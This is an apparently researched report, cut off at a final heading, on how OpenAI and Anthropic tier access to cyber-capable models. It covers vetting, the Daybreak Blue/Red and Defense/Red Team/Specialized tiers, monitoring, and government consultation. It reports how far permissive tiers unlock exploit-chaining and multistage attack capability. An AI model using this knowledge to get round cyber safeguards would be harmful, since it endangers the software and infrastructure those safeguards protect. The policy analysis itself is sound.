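# How AI developers consult government and industry on access to cyber-capable models

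## Background: why access to cyber-capable models is tiered, and who is consulted

A cyber-capable model is an AI model that can find or exploit software flaws well enough to matter to both attackers and defenders. Since early 2026, the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic have released their strongest such models in access tiers. For each tier, the developer decides who may use the model, which checks they must pass and which capabilities they get. The public gets a version that refuses much security work, while a bank's security team that has passed the developer's vetting gets one that refuses less.

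The developers say they had outside input in setting these tiers. OpenAI said its April 2026 action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, was informed by conversations with experts in federal and state government and in large companies. Anthropic has described continuing discussions with US officials about its own model. How much such conversations shape the tiers is harder to establish, and depends on what officials and companies could usefully tell a developer.

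### Why one skill serves both attack and defence

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its owner never intended. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the mistake. A defender might ask a model to find vulnerabilities in her company's code, then ask it for a working exploit, because many suspected flaws turn out to be harmless and an exploit is the surest proof that a flaw is dangerous. She then repairs the code. An attacker would make both requests in much the same words but skip the repair. They differ in whether they have permission to test the target and in what they do with the exploit, and the model's developer usually can't tell either from the request.

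Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) discloses, among other flaws, a 27-year-old mistake that its model Claude Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security that runs firewalls and other critical infrastructure. Anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine could use the mistake to crash it. Anthropic reported the flaw to the maintainers, who fixed it, but a criminal who found it could have used it to knock out firewalls.

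A developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, but it risks blocking defenders if the filter is too strict and helping attackers if it is too lax. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reports that earlier GPT models sometimes refused questions from some of OpenAI's security partners because the answers could help both defenders and attackers. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of Mythos-level capabilities.

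Axios reported in April that some security experts doubted the danger was so large, because many of the flaws AI tools find are neither new nor easy to exploit. If that were generally true, there would be little point in restricting access to the models. Later results have made the objection much weaker. UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating*, which relays a Channel NewsAsia report, describes 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that OpenAI's researchers found with a newer model, GPT-6 Cyber. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated them high-severity and began issuing fixes. OpenAI also claimed working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The Firefox result is stronger evidence because Mozilla judged the severity, whereas the Linux totals come only from OpenAI.

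### From a yes-or-no release to graduated access

If a developer can only release a model or withhold it, both options are bad. Releasing it gives attackers and defenders access on the same day, but defenders need longer to act because they have to write a patch and install it on every machine, while an attacker needs only one unpatched machine.

Withholding a cyber-capable model can also leave defenders unprepared. Competitors catch up, freely downloadable models improve, and a foreign intelligence service may steal the model or build its own. Defenders who never had access to the capability then first encounter it in an attack. Policy researchers call this an offensive overhang. OpenAI's action plan makes a similar argument and rejects both unrestricted release and limiting the capability to a few chosen organisations.

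Graduated access is meant to give defenders a head start. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI argued that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model, so a developer can loosen the model's restrictions for people it has verified. This shifts much of the difficulty from judging requests to judging people, which is also hard. An attacker can pose as a defender or steal a defender's account, and the few organisations with special access become attractive targets.

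In June 2025, policy researchers set out a scheme for access decisions called "differential access", which means shaping access so that defenders gain more than attackers do. They described three approaches on a continuum.

Promote Access suits weaker capabilities, such as those that freely available models already match. The developer offers them openly and encourages defenders to use them. Manage Access is for stronger capabilities, and gives selected users more than the public. In the researchers' example, the maker of a major operating system gets the full model with minimal safeguards. A security start-up gets enough to write an exploit that proves a flaw exists, but not a detailed plan for attacking a particular target, and everyone else gets the ordinary safeguarded version. The third approach, Deny by Default, limits the capability to a few defenders. The researchers reserve it for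 extreme cases, such as a model that would give a poorly funded criminal group the skills of a state.

The choice between these approaches depends on two variables. The first is the model's capability, which the researchers suggest measuring on a scale from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. The scale runs from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). A model's overall score is its highest score in any area, so a model that scores 2 on one kind of task and 5 on another is rated 5.

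The other variable is the defender, whom the researchers assess on maturity and criticality. Maturity means how secure an organisation is and how well it could use the tool. Criticality means how much else depends on that organisation. Large software makers and cloud providers score high on both and rank near the top for access, as do security agencies such as the US National Security Agency (NSA). Independent security researchers are less critical but mature enough to help many others, and are a secondary priority.

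The scheme is hard to apply to organisations that are critical but have immature security, such as many operators of energy and water systems. It gives these operators high priority but recommends advanced access only for organisations that meet a security baseline, which some of them would presumably fail. To address this, OpenAI proposes reaching small utilities, hospitals and school districts through intermediaries, such as firms that run security for many clients.

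Outside advice is most useful on this second variable. A developer can measure its own model, but it is much less likely to know which obscure supplier a power grid depends on or which sector a hostile state is probing this month. OpenAI asked for roughly this kind of help when it wrote that government could identify the federal missions, infrastructure sectors and supply-chain risks where its models would do the most good.

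### The announcements of April 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. The company said the model had already turned up thousands of serious flaws, and that no major operating system or web browser was free of them. Anthropic took an approach close to Deny by Default, giving the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, through a restricted programme called Project Glasswing.

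OpenAI followed on 14 April with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a cyber-permissive version of GPT-5.4, trained to refuse fewer security requests and able to analyse compiled software without the source code. OpenAI offered it to the highest tiers of Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC), a programme it had begun in February and now planned to extend to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. This arrangement roughly matches Manage Access as the 2025 scheme describes it.

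OpenAI and Anthropic presented their difference as one of principle. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, told CNN that the company did not think it should be "the sole determinants of who gets access" (Gold, *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*). Anthropic held that a slower rollout would restrain the arms race with hackers.

In practice, the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic was narrower. OpenAI also began with a limited group of vetted users for its most permissive model. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) gave its first list of participating companies. Five of the 17 were also Anthropic launch partners: Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks.

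The two programmes have since grown more alike. On 6 October Anthropic reorganised its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers and said Glasswing members would move into the most specialised one. OpenAI now calls its access programme for defenders Daybreak, and it gave GPT-6 Cyber first to a limited group of customers in a level called Daybreak Red. Access has also spread beyond American companies. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO's communications agency, the EU's cyber agency ENISA and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland among those with access to its cyber models.

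### Consultation, testing and approval

In late April, Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported that both companies were "working with government agencies to determine who will have access". That phrase could describe three quite different relationships.

Consultation means seeking advice that the developer remains free to ignore. OpenAI held a hands-on workshop in Washington for people from the Pentagon, the White House, the Department of Homeland Security and the defence research agency DARPA. According to Gold, it planned to come back in the following weeks to gather feedback on its tools and its policy proposals. Nothing obliged OpenAI to act on what it heard. (The workshop alone would count only as a briefing. Asking for views is what makes it consultation.)

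OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to UK AISI and to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, so they could test its cyber capabilities and safeguards. Test results may strongly influence a release, but testing a model does not in itself give an organization the power to stop it.

Approval means the power to permit or refuse a release. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI restricted its new model GPT-5.6 Sol at the Trump administration's request. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that only customers the administration had approved, roughly 20 at first, could use it. OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default.

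Real arrangements don't always fit one of these categories. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company reviews every application for its most specialised tier "in collaboration with the US government". It does not say which agency takes part or whether that agency can veto an applicant. The arrangement is approval if the agency has a veto, and consultation about individual customers if it doesn't.

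### The bodies involved

Several American agencies first gained a formal task under Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, which called for a voluntary process of government review before release. Under the order, the NSA's director determines which models count as "covered frontier models" (Federal Register, 2026). Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* lists the officials whom the director consults. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* covers smaller assignments. State and local authorities are among the intended recipients of AI defensive tools under the order, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026).

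| Body | General function | Part in access to cyber-capable models |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Signals intelligence and protection of national security systems | Determines which models the June order covers; was testing Mythos Preview in April, according to Axios |
| CISA (Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) | Helps civilian agencies and infrastructure operators defend themselves | Develops the classified capability tests with NSA and the Treasury; advises NSA's director on coverage |
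| ONCD (Office of the National Cyber Director) | Coordinates cyber policy from the White House | Its head advises on coverage and has met AI developers and major banks, as Gold reported |
| OSTP (Office of Science and Technology Policy) | Advises the president on science and technology | The president's science assistant, who usually also heads OSTP, advises on coverage |
| OMB (Office of Management and Budget) | Prepares the federal budget and oversees agencies | Helps identify grant money for research on AI vulnerability detection |
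| Department of Commerce and CAISI | Commerce regulates trade and exports; CAISI tests frontier models | CAISI evaluates models under agreements with developers; Commerce effectively banned an Anthropic model for two weeks in June, as AsiaOne reported |
| UK AISI | Tests frontier models for the British government | Evaluates American models, including GPT-5.4-Cyber, and publishes many results |
| State governments | Run public services and their own networks | Receive briefings and seek access for their defenders |
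| Commercial partners | Banks, cloud providers, software makers and security firms | Use models early and report what works and what the safeguards wrongly block |

Many of these bodies have more than one interest, since an agency that advises on who should get a model may also want to use it. The NSA is the clearest case. It tests models, determines which ones the government's process covers, and has its own defensive uses for them.

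### Four questions about accountability

Public accountability is a decision-maker's duty to disclose and explain a decision to people outside the arrangement, who can question it and impose consequences. Private advice can be legitimate, since the NSA has to keep some of what it knows about hostile states secret and a bank will not discuss its weak points in public. But tiered access determines who can defend themselves first, so those left out have a fair claim to know how the developer or the government set the tiers.

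The duty to consult becomes specific enough to check when we ask whom the developer consulted, what it asked them, what changed as a result, and who outside the arrangement can check the answers.

In describing its action plan, OpenAI credits "cybersecurity and national security experts across federal and state government and major commercial entities" but does not name them. The plan also does not record what OpenAI asked the experts or which of its five pillars they influenced. Without names, readers cannot ask the experts for these details.

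In August, NSA's deputy director discussed the agency's role in the voluntary testing programme but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports that companies have struggled to understand the White House's "trusted partner" programme, which gives its members advanced models before their public release.

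The fourth question matters most once those consulted approve access rather than just advise on it, because a company denied access can no longer take its complaint to the developer alone. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, raised this objection to the June restrictions. She complained of "No law. No process. No oversight," AsiaOne reported, and said political appointees were choosing company by company who got the newest model.

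## How an access tier works, from application to withdrawal

OpenAI has renamed and rearranged its access programme several times since February. Daybreak is its suite of security products. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, the suite started with five parts, including a model called GPT-5.5-Cyber, an agent that scans code for flaws, and a partner programme for security companies. Another part was Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC), which OpenAI used to decide who could work with the more permissive models. OpenAI's June help page, *Trusted Access for Cyber*, called TAC "the governance model for OpenAI Daybreak". By November OpenAI was treating "Daybreak Access" and TAC as two names for one programme, so a company that applies to Daybreak's restricted tiers is applying to TAC.

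### Getting into OpenAI's programme

An organisation applies to OpenAI by submitting a form that asks who it is, who its contact person is, what relationship it already has with OpenAI and how it intends to use the programme. The person submitting the form attests that the answers are accurate and that they have the authority to sign. The answers become part of the contract, and the customer is in material breach if an answer is false, or if it stops being true and the customer doesn't report the change.

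Persona, a company that verifies identities, then emails the contact person, asking them to complete a "know your business" check. After this check, OpenAI runs its own eligibility and suitability checks, according to its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. It then tells the organisation whether it qualifies for Daybreak Blue (the lower of the two restricted tiers), Daybreak Red (the higher), or both.

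Individuals apply separately. They must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan and prove who they are. The identity check involves a government ID and signals such as the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Applicants also need a hardware security key, a small physical device used for signing in. A stolen password alone isn't enough to get into the account, which makes it harder for attackers to steal trusted access. In August OpenAI offered both tiers to approved individuals. By the end of November it took applications for Red only from organisations, though it noted that some individuals might have Red as an exception.

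In its April action plan, OpenAI said it would base tiers on identity, use case, security posture and defensive impact, and would require more of users as models became more capable or permissive. Some of this is easy to check, such as whether a company exists, which Persona can confirm, and whether an account has a hardware key. Use case is harder to check because an attacker can describe the same work a defender would. Defensive impact, which OpenAI's help pages describe as the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, is a matter of judgment. OpenAI gives no weights or minimum scores for these factors, so an applicant who is strong on one and weak on another can't predict the result.

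Rejected applicants learn little about why they were rejected. OpenAI says its support staff cannot override a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it. In a post on OpenAI's community forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, one applicant described passing Persona's check and then getting a message that either OpenAI couldn't verify their identity or their account was ineligible. Support told them it had no way to find out which. The same person said Anthropic's programme had verified them instantly.

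That is one complaint, and the applicant suspected a bug. OpenAI has also admitted to a technical error in verifying Blue users. It removed access from the affected accounts, apologised, and told their owners to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access.

### What each tier unlocks

System-level safeguards outside the model screen security requests and can block them before the model finishes answering. The model may also refuse a request itself, because OpenAI trained it to. When OpenAI introduced the Blue and Red tiers on 10 August, Blue removed the outside screening from GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's general-purpose model. Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuses less often and has extra training in finding and exploiting flaws.

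The tiers differ greatly in practice. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as linking several exploits together or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% under Red. Blue members may still gain a lot on everyday work like analysing malware, which this test doesn't measure. But a defender who needs to prove that a difficult exploit works would gain little from Blue and would need access to Red.

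After an organisation is approved, an administrator must enable the tier for particular staff or projects before anyone can use it. This lets the organisation limit the permissive model to its security team. Staff who work in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, must also switch Daybreak on before making a request. OpenAI can block some requests even under Red.

### The restrictions on GPT-6 Astra

Blue became more restrictive with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed Astra in August after the model reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra the company's first model at the Critical cyber level of its Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for classifying dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High.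 That month, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

OpenAI then released Astra more widely, but with standard safeguards. In mid-November those safeguards still applied to Blue members. OpenAI said it was working on reduced refusals for them and pointed them to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in the meantime. Organisations with Red could get reduced refusals on Astra. By the end of the month OpenAI also listed a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. A Blue user in a Red-approved organisation could get reduced refusals on the original Astra, but could get them on the successor only if Red was switched on for the request.

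In August, a vetted individual could use OpenAI's strongest public model without the outside screen. By November, individuals could not use the strongest models that way, because doing so required Red, which they could no longer apply for.

On 5 November OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the scope a researcher sets. Membership of Red doesn't include access to the model, so an organisation needs separate approval. Once approved, it can use the model in Codex or through OpenAI's API. By default, the API accepts connections to the model only from approved network addresses.

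### Monitoring, downgrade and removal

Once a customer has access, OpenAI's automated systems check requests for abuse as they come in. OpenAI also reviews activity afterwards and compares it with threat intelligence to spot hijacked accounts and accounts that belong to known attackers. OpenAI has GPT-6 Cyber check in with it more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which relays reporting by CyberScoop.

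Customers must tell OpenAI immediately if they suspect that someone has used their credentials without permission or for an unapproved purpose. They may not resell access or build it into a product for their clients. If they break the terms and a third party sues, they must cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual cap on their liability doesn't apply.

Under the action plan, OpenAI can respond to rising risk with stricter blocking, lower usage quotas, a fresh login or a move to a lower tier, and can remove a customer where it detects abuse. The plan says safeguards should adapt "quickly, proportionately, and based on evidence". The contract gives OpenAI much more latitude, allowing it to take any action it considers necessary "in its sole discretion" to protect its services or its business, including ending access without a refund. A customer who thought a suspension disproportionate could cite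 the action plan, but would have little in the contract to enforce.

Some removals involve no suspicion of abuse. An individual who turns off the required account security, or no longer has a qualifying key, can lose Blue access and drop back to ordinary ChatGPT. Even after fixing the problem, the person has to apply again, and OpenAI may say no.

### Anthropic's route from Glasswing to three tiers

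Anthropic began Project Glasswing by choosing which organisations to invite. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that the first partners used Claude Mythos Preview to scan their own code and had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities by early June. Anthropic then admitted more organisations. Alongside Glasswing, it ran the original Cyber Verification Program, which gave vetted security teams looser safeguards on its less powerful Opus and Sonnet models.

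Little public information exists on what Glasswing members owed Anthropic in return for access. Anthropic later claimed that partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* says the figure came from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* says there were 33. Anthropic would hardly have needed a survey if every member had been required to report its findings, so any reporting duty was probably narrower than that.

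Anthropic published a system card for Mythos 5 in June and followed it with Mythos 5.1. In October the company merged its two programmes. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three new tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1. The models on general sale still have safeguards that block most cyber work. Access to the Mythos model is therefore no longer limited to a small group, but an applicant's tier determines how much security work the safeguards allow.

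Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes who can join:

- Defense Access covers incident investigation, malware analysis and checking whether flaws are real. Businesses, universities, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply. Anthropic aims to answer within a few days.
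- Red Team Access adds authorised break-in tests and simulated attacks. Only organisations can apply, and a review may take weeks. Anthropic still blocks actions that could cause physical harm or widespread disruption, such as deploying ransomware.
- Specialized Access is for a small group with permission to test systems whose failure could endanger lives or markets, such as power grids and flight systems. Anthropic reviews these applicants with the US government. Glasswing members move here without a new review for the models they already use.

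Higher tiers also have stricter security requirements. Punto Informatico reports that Defense Access requires identity verification and a subscription, while Red Team Access also requires company verification, controlled credentials and phishing-resistant login. Anthropic requires customers to let it retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse, but it temporarily exempts some organisations that already had approval to use its top models without retention.

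Anthropic tested its tiers on a benchmark of ten multistage cyber operations, with five attempts at each. Outside the programme, safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they stopped 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the model completed 34. The test isn't comparable with OpenAI's, which counts answers to single requests, but in both companies' tests the first restricted tier unlocked little offensive capability and the second unlocked most of it. Each company ran the tests of its own safeguards.

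### The two designs compared

| | OpenAI: TAC within Daybreak | Anthropic: Glasswing, then the expanded Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Organisations and individuals apply | Anthropic chose Glasswing members; since October, defenders apply |
| Restricted tiers | Blue and Red, with separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber | One Glasswing group at first; now Defense, Red Team and Specialized |
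| Who vets applicants | OpenAI, with Persona checking identity | Anthropic, joined by the US government for Specialized Access |
| Individuals | Blue only, apart from exceptions | Defense Access only |
| Permitted use | Authorised defensive work; no resale or use in customer-facing products | Glasswing partners scanned their own code; the new tiers range from malware analysis to tests of power grids |
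| Reporting and monitoring | Customers report suspected misuse and changes to their application; OpenAI monitors use | Anthropic surveyed Glasswing partners for results; it now retains data to monitor use |
| Company's argument | Attackers won't wait, so many defenders need the tools soon | A small group should secure the most critical software first |

OpenAI's first argument for broad access is that strong cyber capabilities will spread whatever it does. According to the action plan, criminals already use weaker models, and security depends on thousands of organisations, too many for a short list. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. OpenAI still chooses between applicants when it approves one for Red and leaves another in Blue. Its claim to be different is based on letting many more people apply and judging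 them by stated factors.

Anthropic argues that access should start narrow so that the makers of the most important software have time to repair it before attackers get the same tools. The results lend this some support. Punto Informatico reports over 9,300 patches so far, against roughly 135,000 flaws that Glasswing partners and Anthropic had found. Even allowing for patches that fix several flaws at once, far more flaws had been found than fixed. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April, attackers could have used it to look for the same flaws before most of them were fixed.

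I think the value of a narrow start depends mainly on how long attackers will go without comparable tools from elsewhere. If they already have such tools, restrictions mostly hold back defenders. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that some security researchers make this complaint about OpenAI's own programme. They say the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage to attackers who use freely downloadable models with the safeguards removed.

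### A water utility and a security vendor apply for the same model

Suppose a water utility with two IT staff asks OpenAI for access to GPT-6 Cyber, and so does a security vendor with thousands of clients. Both fill in the same form and sign the same attestations. Everything they need for this step is public, and each can tell whether it has completed the step properly.

Both applicants then pass Persona's check because they are real organisations. OpenAI next checks their "suitability", but it has published no criteria for this, so neither knows what would make it unsuitable.

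GPT-6 Cyber is available only within Red, so each must next persuade OpenAI to admit it. OpenAI says Red is for advanced, authorised security assessments and controlled vulnerability research. The vendor employs a team to do this work, and the action plan gives priority to companies whose work protects thousands or millions of others. When OpenAI announced its first participants in April, it called them "world-renowned for enterprise security leadership". The utility's best argument is that a town depends on it. But the action plan says many small utilities lack the capacity to run frontier cyber models directly, so OpenAI would probably offer it Blue or refer it to an intermediary. No published rule specifies how much security expertise is enough, or whether hiring a consultant would count.

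The vendor now needs separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI publishes the technical conditions, such as single sign-on, and a competent IT department can meet them. OpenAI says the model is initially available only to Red organisations it has approved, but doesn't explain how it chooses among those that meet the conditions.

Even if OpenAI approves the vendor for ordinary Daybreak access, the vendor can't add the utility to its account or sell it a service that runs on Daybreak, because that access covers internal work only. To sell such a service, the vendor needs the partner programme, which lets approved security companies build OpenAI's cyber capabilities into their own products. *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models* (Ticong, 2026) presents the new tiers as an option for firms that run security for others. The utility's protection therefore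 depends on another decision by OpenAI, about a vendor the utility may not have chosen with Daybreak access in mind.

Intermediaries also bring risks. TechInformed points out that this route shifts part of the oversight onto them. It cites a report by the security company Guardz in which 26% of detections were abuse of remote management tools, the software such providers use to run their clients' machines. If OpenAI suspends the vendor, the utility also loses the service, even though it did nothing wrong, and it has no contract with OpenAI under which to contest the suspension.

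The utility could also ask for subsidised access. OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders, but the application form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, says that applying guarantees neither funding nor access to a model. The utility would need separate approval for each.

The utility would have a simpler start with Anthropic. Infrastructure operators can apply for Defense Access, which includes Mythos 5.1, and should hear back within days. If the utility wants to test its treatment plant's controls, the process is less straightforward, because Anthropic's examples of high-risk systems include power grids and telecom networks but not water. Someone has to decide whether a treatment plant also counts as high-risk. If it does, the utility needs Specialized Access and the US government joins the review.

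### Decisions open to outside advice

Developers can share some of these choices with outside bodies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) compares three ways of assigning AI systems to tiers. Developers can do it themselves, which is fast but provides no independent check. Regulators can set thresholds in law, which carries authority but is slow and coarse. The third option, which Toh and Jain prefer, is an independent body that publishes the criteria and certifies the results. Such a body could set the requirements for Red, but it would struggle to vet thousands of applicants in days, so companies would probably keep some discretion over individual cases.

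Short of handing over the decision, a developer can ask for advice on at least six matters:

- How capable a model must be before it needs restricted access. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra came with tighter limits than its High rating for GPT-5.6 Sol, and government testers could say whether the line between the two sits in the right place.
- Who is eligible for each tier. Security firms know which credentials a real penetration tester has, and infrastructure operators know what a small utility can realistically manage.
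- Which sectors come first. OpenAI chose to start with finance. Officials who see attacks across the whole economy might put water or hospitals higher.
- What to monitor and when to cut someone off. Agencies can share the methods of known attackers, while customers can report how often legitimate work sets off an alarm.
- Which foreign organisations to admit. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and OpenAI says it will expand access with "trusted democratic allies and partners". Anthropic admitted a few undisclosed Indian organisations to Glasswing, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*. Diplomats and intelligence agencies have obvious views on such choices.
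- When to widen access. Software makers know how many of their flaws still lack a patch, and security agencies may know how close rival models are. A developer needs both to judge whether Blue members should get reduced refusals on Astra now or in six months.

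## Briefings and workshops: how developers take advice from government

OpenAI said that conversations with federal, state and commercial experts had informed its April action plan. It gave no dates for them, so it is unclear whether they took place early enough to shape its decisions on access. OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber in February and added its higher tiers on 14 April. On 22 April, Axios reported that the company had spent the past week briefing federal agencies, state governments and allies. The action plan came about a week later. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) covered it on 29 April, although Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies* dates it to 30 April.

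The reported briefings began after OpenAI had set up the first tiers. Officials could still have influenced the plan or later changes to the tiers, and OpenAI may have had earlier, unreported conversations.

### The Washington demonstration and workshop

On Tuesday 21 April, OpenAI demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber in Washington to about 50 cyber defence practitioners from across the federal government. Most of them oversaw day-to-day security work, according to Axios. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told them the company's approach would let more organisations, such as local water utilities, use advanced AI tools. Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy, said OpenAI hoped to work with departments to choose the most important uses and build channels for sharing threat intelligence.

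Both of Baker's points appear in the action plan as proposals. The audience may have encouraged these proposals, but OpenAI published the plan only eight or nine days later, so the company had probably already drafted much of it.

The hands-on workshop Gold described, with people from the Pentagon, the White House, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and DARPA, was probably the same event. The city and the kind of audience match, and Gold wrote around the time the plan came out. But neither outlet confirms it, and a demonstration for practitioners isn't quite the same as a workshop where agency representatives test a model. If there were two events, the figure of 50 applies only to the first and the list of agencies only to the second.

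Either way, OpenAI meant to gather feedback only on a return visit after publishing the plan, so the feedback can't have informed the plan. OpenAI doesn't appear to have said publicly whether the visit took place or, if it did, what officials said.

After the April event, OpenAI opened its access programme, previously limited to a select group of partners, to vetted defenders at every level of government. Officials may have asked for this, but OpenAI would have had good reason to do it anyway if it wanted government customers. Infosecurity Magazine pointed out that OpenAI was seeking closer government ties while Anthropic was in a dispute with the Trump administration.

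### Allies and state governments

OpenAI also began briefing members of Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Axios reported that the purpose was "to get them vetted and signed up", which describes enrolling users rather than asking them for advice. A source told Axios that government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial customers.

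The evidence for these briefings is thin. Reuters could not verify Axios' report, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to *OpenAI Briefs US Agencies on Cybersecurity Product* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Newsmax.

Even less is public about the states. Axios reported that OpenAI was working with state governments to get them access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, but neither Axios nor OpenAI named any of them. If the action plan's claim is accurate, OpenAI spoke to at least one state expert before publishing the plan. That person could have been a governor's cyber adviser or a technician asking how to apply for access, and the two would have given OpenAI very different advice.

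### Anthropic's briefings on Mythos Preview

Anthropic spoke to US officials about Mythos before releasing it. A company official said Anthropic had briefed senior people across the US government on everything the model could do, including its offensive uses, according to *US government works to give agencies use of Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that co-founder Jack Clark confirmed the company had briefed the administration. AI Magazine's *Inside Anthropic CEO's Mythos Talk with the White House* quotes a company statement about "ongoing discussions with US government officials". None of these accounts names the officials Anthropic briefed before the release.

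These officials had a chance to influence who got the model first, but there's no sign that they did. Bloomberg attributes the limited release to worry inside Anthropic, after testers used the model to find the kind of critical bugs that normally only the world's best hackers can find. The public accounts don't show whether officials agreed with the decision or pushed for a different list of partners.

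The briefings may have worked better as a warning. On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met Wall Street leaders at the Treasury. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risk and were taking precautions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Many of the executives were already in town for another meeting, but Bessent and Powell are unlikely to have called them together that day without hearing about the model beforehand.

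Bessent's concern about the banks also helped reopen contact between Anthropic and the White House, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). On 17 April, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles. The Miami Herald learned who attended from anonymous sources. The White House said publicly that the two sides had discussed "shared approaches and protocols" and promised similar talks with other AI companies, Global News reported.

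This meeting looks more like a negotiation, because each side had something the other wanted. In February, President Trump had banned federal agencies from using Anthropic's software, and in March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk. Yet the Treasury and other agencies wanted to join the organisations with access to Mythos Preview, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites two sources who thought a deal could come soon.

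An email from the White House budget office, OMB, comes closer to describing advice on access. Three days before the meeting, OMB's chief information officer, Gregory Barbaccia, told Cabinet departments in the email that the office was working with model providers and the intelligence community to put safeguards in place before agencies might receive a "modified version" of the model. Officials may therefore have had a say in how the government's version would behave, but the email gives no sign that they had a say in the version that went to Apple or JPMorganChase.

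OpenAI and Anthropic later briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, in separate classified sessions on 23 April. News' *OpenAI, Anthropic brief US House Committee over new AI models* (2026), citing Axios, describes these as among the first such briefings for lawmakers.

Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI do not appear to have made comparable public statements about briefing officials before releasing a cyber-capable model, but they may still have given briefings. At a public House hearing on 4 June where a Google executive testified, the subcommittee's chair mentioned earlier roundtables and briefings with "the leading AI laboratories", according to the transcript in Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. The AI Now Institute lists Google, Microsoft and Meta among the companies in the government's August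 review process. The difference is probably that OpenAI and Anthropic have said more about their contacts.

### The White House questions the companies

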